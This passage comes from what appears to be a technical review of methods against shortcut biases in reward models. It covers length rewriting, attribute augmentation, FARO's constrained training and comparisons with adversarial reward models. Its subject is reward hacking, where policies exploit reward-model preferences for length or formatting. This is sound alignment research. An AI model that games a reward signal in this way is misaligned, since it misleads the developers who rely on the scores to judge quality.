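The method assumes that an answer's length can change without affecting its content. If shortening A removes useful information, the preference may reverse because the answer got worse, not because the model is biased toward long answers, so the 47% figure could be too high. The new labels are also uncertain because they come from the reference model's ranking, and people did not compare B with the shortened A. A classifier checked whether the rewrites kept or changed the content as intended, but it rejected at most about 1% of them, and two texts with the same meaning can still differ in clarity.

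Rewrites that change quality can also create a new bias. In the toy model, suppose developers train the reward model to score a response and its shortened version equally. If shortening a response by one standard deviation also lowers its quality by 0.2 standard deviations, the scores are equal only when the weight on length is −0.2. Best-of-100 would then select responses 0.49 standard deviations shorter than average.

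Other methods add the shortcut to the rejected response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds training examples that teach reward models to disfavour attributes such as length, jargon and vagueness. It mixes in ordinary human comparisons to limit side effects, and reports less bias on all five attributes tested. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, picks out those unrelated to quality, and adds the corresponding attributes to rejected responses.

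If adding the attribute makes the rejected response worse, the reward model can rank the pair correctly based on the drop in quality and may keep the shortcut. If the addition provides useful detail, the preference label may be wrong. If the attribute appears mostly in rejected responses, penalising it lowers the training loss. Adding the attribute to some chosen responses too would reduce that benefit.

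Kim and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, but guessing would get 50%, so the reward model may have lost the length bias without learning to judge these pairs. Average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before and 50.6% after. The reward model still seems to have learned something useful, because policies trained on it had a length-corrected win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for policies trained on the original reward model, and their answers were about half as long.

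### Does constrained training bring back the game?

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models to treat demographic groups similarly, using a method called FARO. One version of FARO requires the average probability that the model gives to the human-preferred response to be nearly equal across groups. If the groups were instead pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one, this constraint would limit a gap like the one that FiMi-RM reduced.

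The objective is

min over the reward model, max over μ ≥ 0: L_pref + μ·(constraint violations)

where μ is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. A multiplier grows as long as the reward model violates its constraint. Training measures the violation directly, so it doesn't depend on an adversary's ability to detect the shortcut. Developers choose how large a violation to tolerate instead of choosing λ.

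In the toy game, a multiplier on the covariance of score and length plays the same role as the adversary's number *a* in the payoff a·w, so updating it and w simultaneously could make them cycle. Choi and colleagues instead train the reward model almost to convergence before each multiplier update. Suppose the preference loss is a parabola in w with a slope of −0.25 at w = 0 and a curvature of 0.5. With a multiplier step size of 0.1, w starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 20% each round, falling below 0.01 within 20 rounds without changing sign. However, retraining the reward model every round takes more computation.

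This convergence depends on the loss being convex, which neural-network losses generally aren't. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) gives a simple example in which no single model and set of multipliers is an equilibrium. A random mixture of models can be an equilibrium, but it may satisfy the constraint only on average. For example, the mixture could give equal probability to a model with a length weight of 0.5 and a model with a length weight of −0.5. Best-of-100 would then select responses 1.12 standard deviations too long with the first model and 1.12 too short with the second.

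FARO returns the average of the weights from all rounds, and the proof of its fairness guarantee relies on convexity. For example, one network might multiply quality by 1 in both its encoder and its head, while another multiplies it by −1 in both. Each network's score equals quality, but a network with their average weights gives every response the same score. The published algorithm starts every round from random weights, which makes such mismatches likely. Starting each round from the same pretrained model would probably reduce them.

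The constraint also applies only to average scores, so it would not rule out the earlier example, in which long and short responses have the same average but different spreads.

Choi and colleagues tested FARO on demographic bias, not length. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy changed by less than a point. But they compared this with the original language model rather than with a reward model trained on the same data without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the preference training itself.

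### Comparisons with adversarially trained reward models

The papers on BiasReducer, CIRM, RRM, length rewriting and FARO don't compare their methods with an adversarially trained reward model. The direct comparisons come from developers of adversarial systems, who compared their systems with different alternatives. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with ODIN and the MMD penalty, and Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with ODIN. Li and colleagues compared DIR with a length penalty and with deleting the planted pairs. Deleting the pairs reduced the formatting bias about as well as DIR but gave lower accuracy on RewardBench.

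ODIN appears in several of these papers, but its results vary too much to support an indirect comparison. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that a policy trained with ODIN had a length-corrected win rate 15 points above that of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, while Kim and colleagues found it was 7 points below. The two groups used different language models and trained the policies differently.

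RM-Bench has a similar problem. BiasReducer averaged 60.8% on the hard comparisons, between DIR's 47.9% at λ = 1 and 64.4% at λ = 10. But BiasReducer's five reward models scored from 44.6% to 60.0% before any edit, so differences between starting models could easily outweigh differences between the methods.
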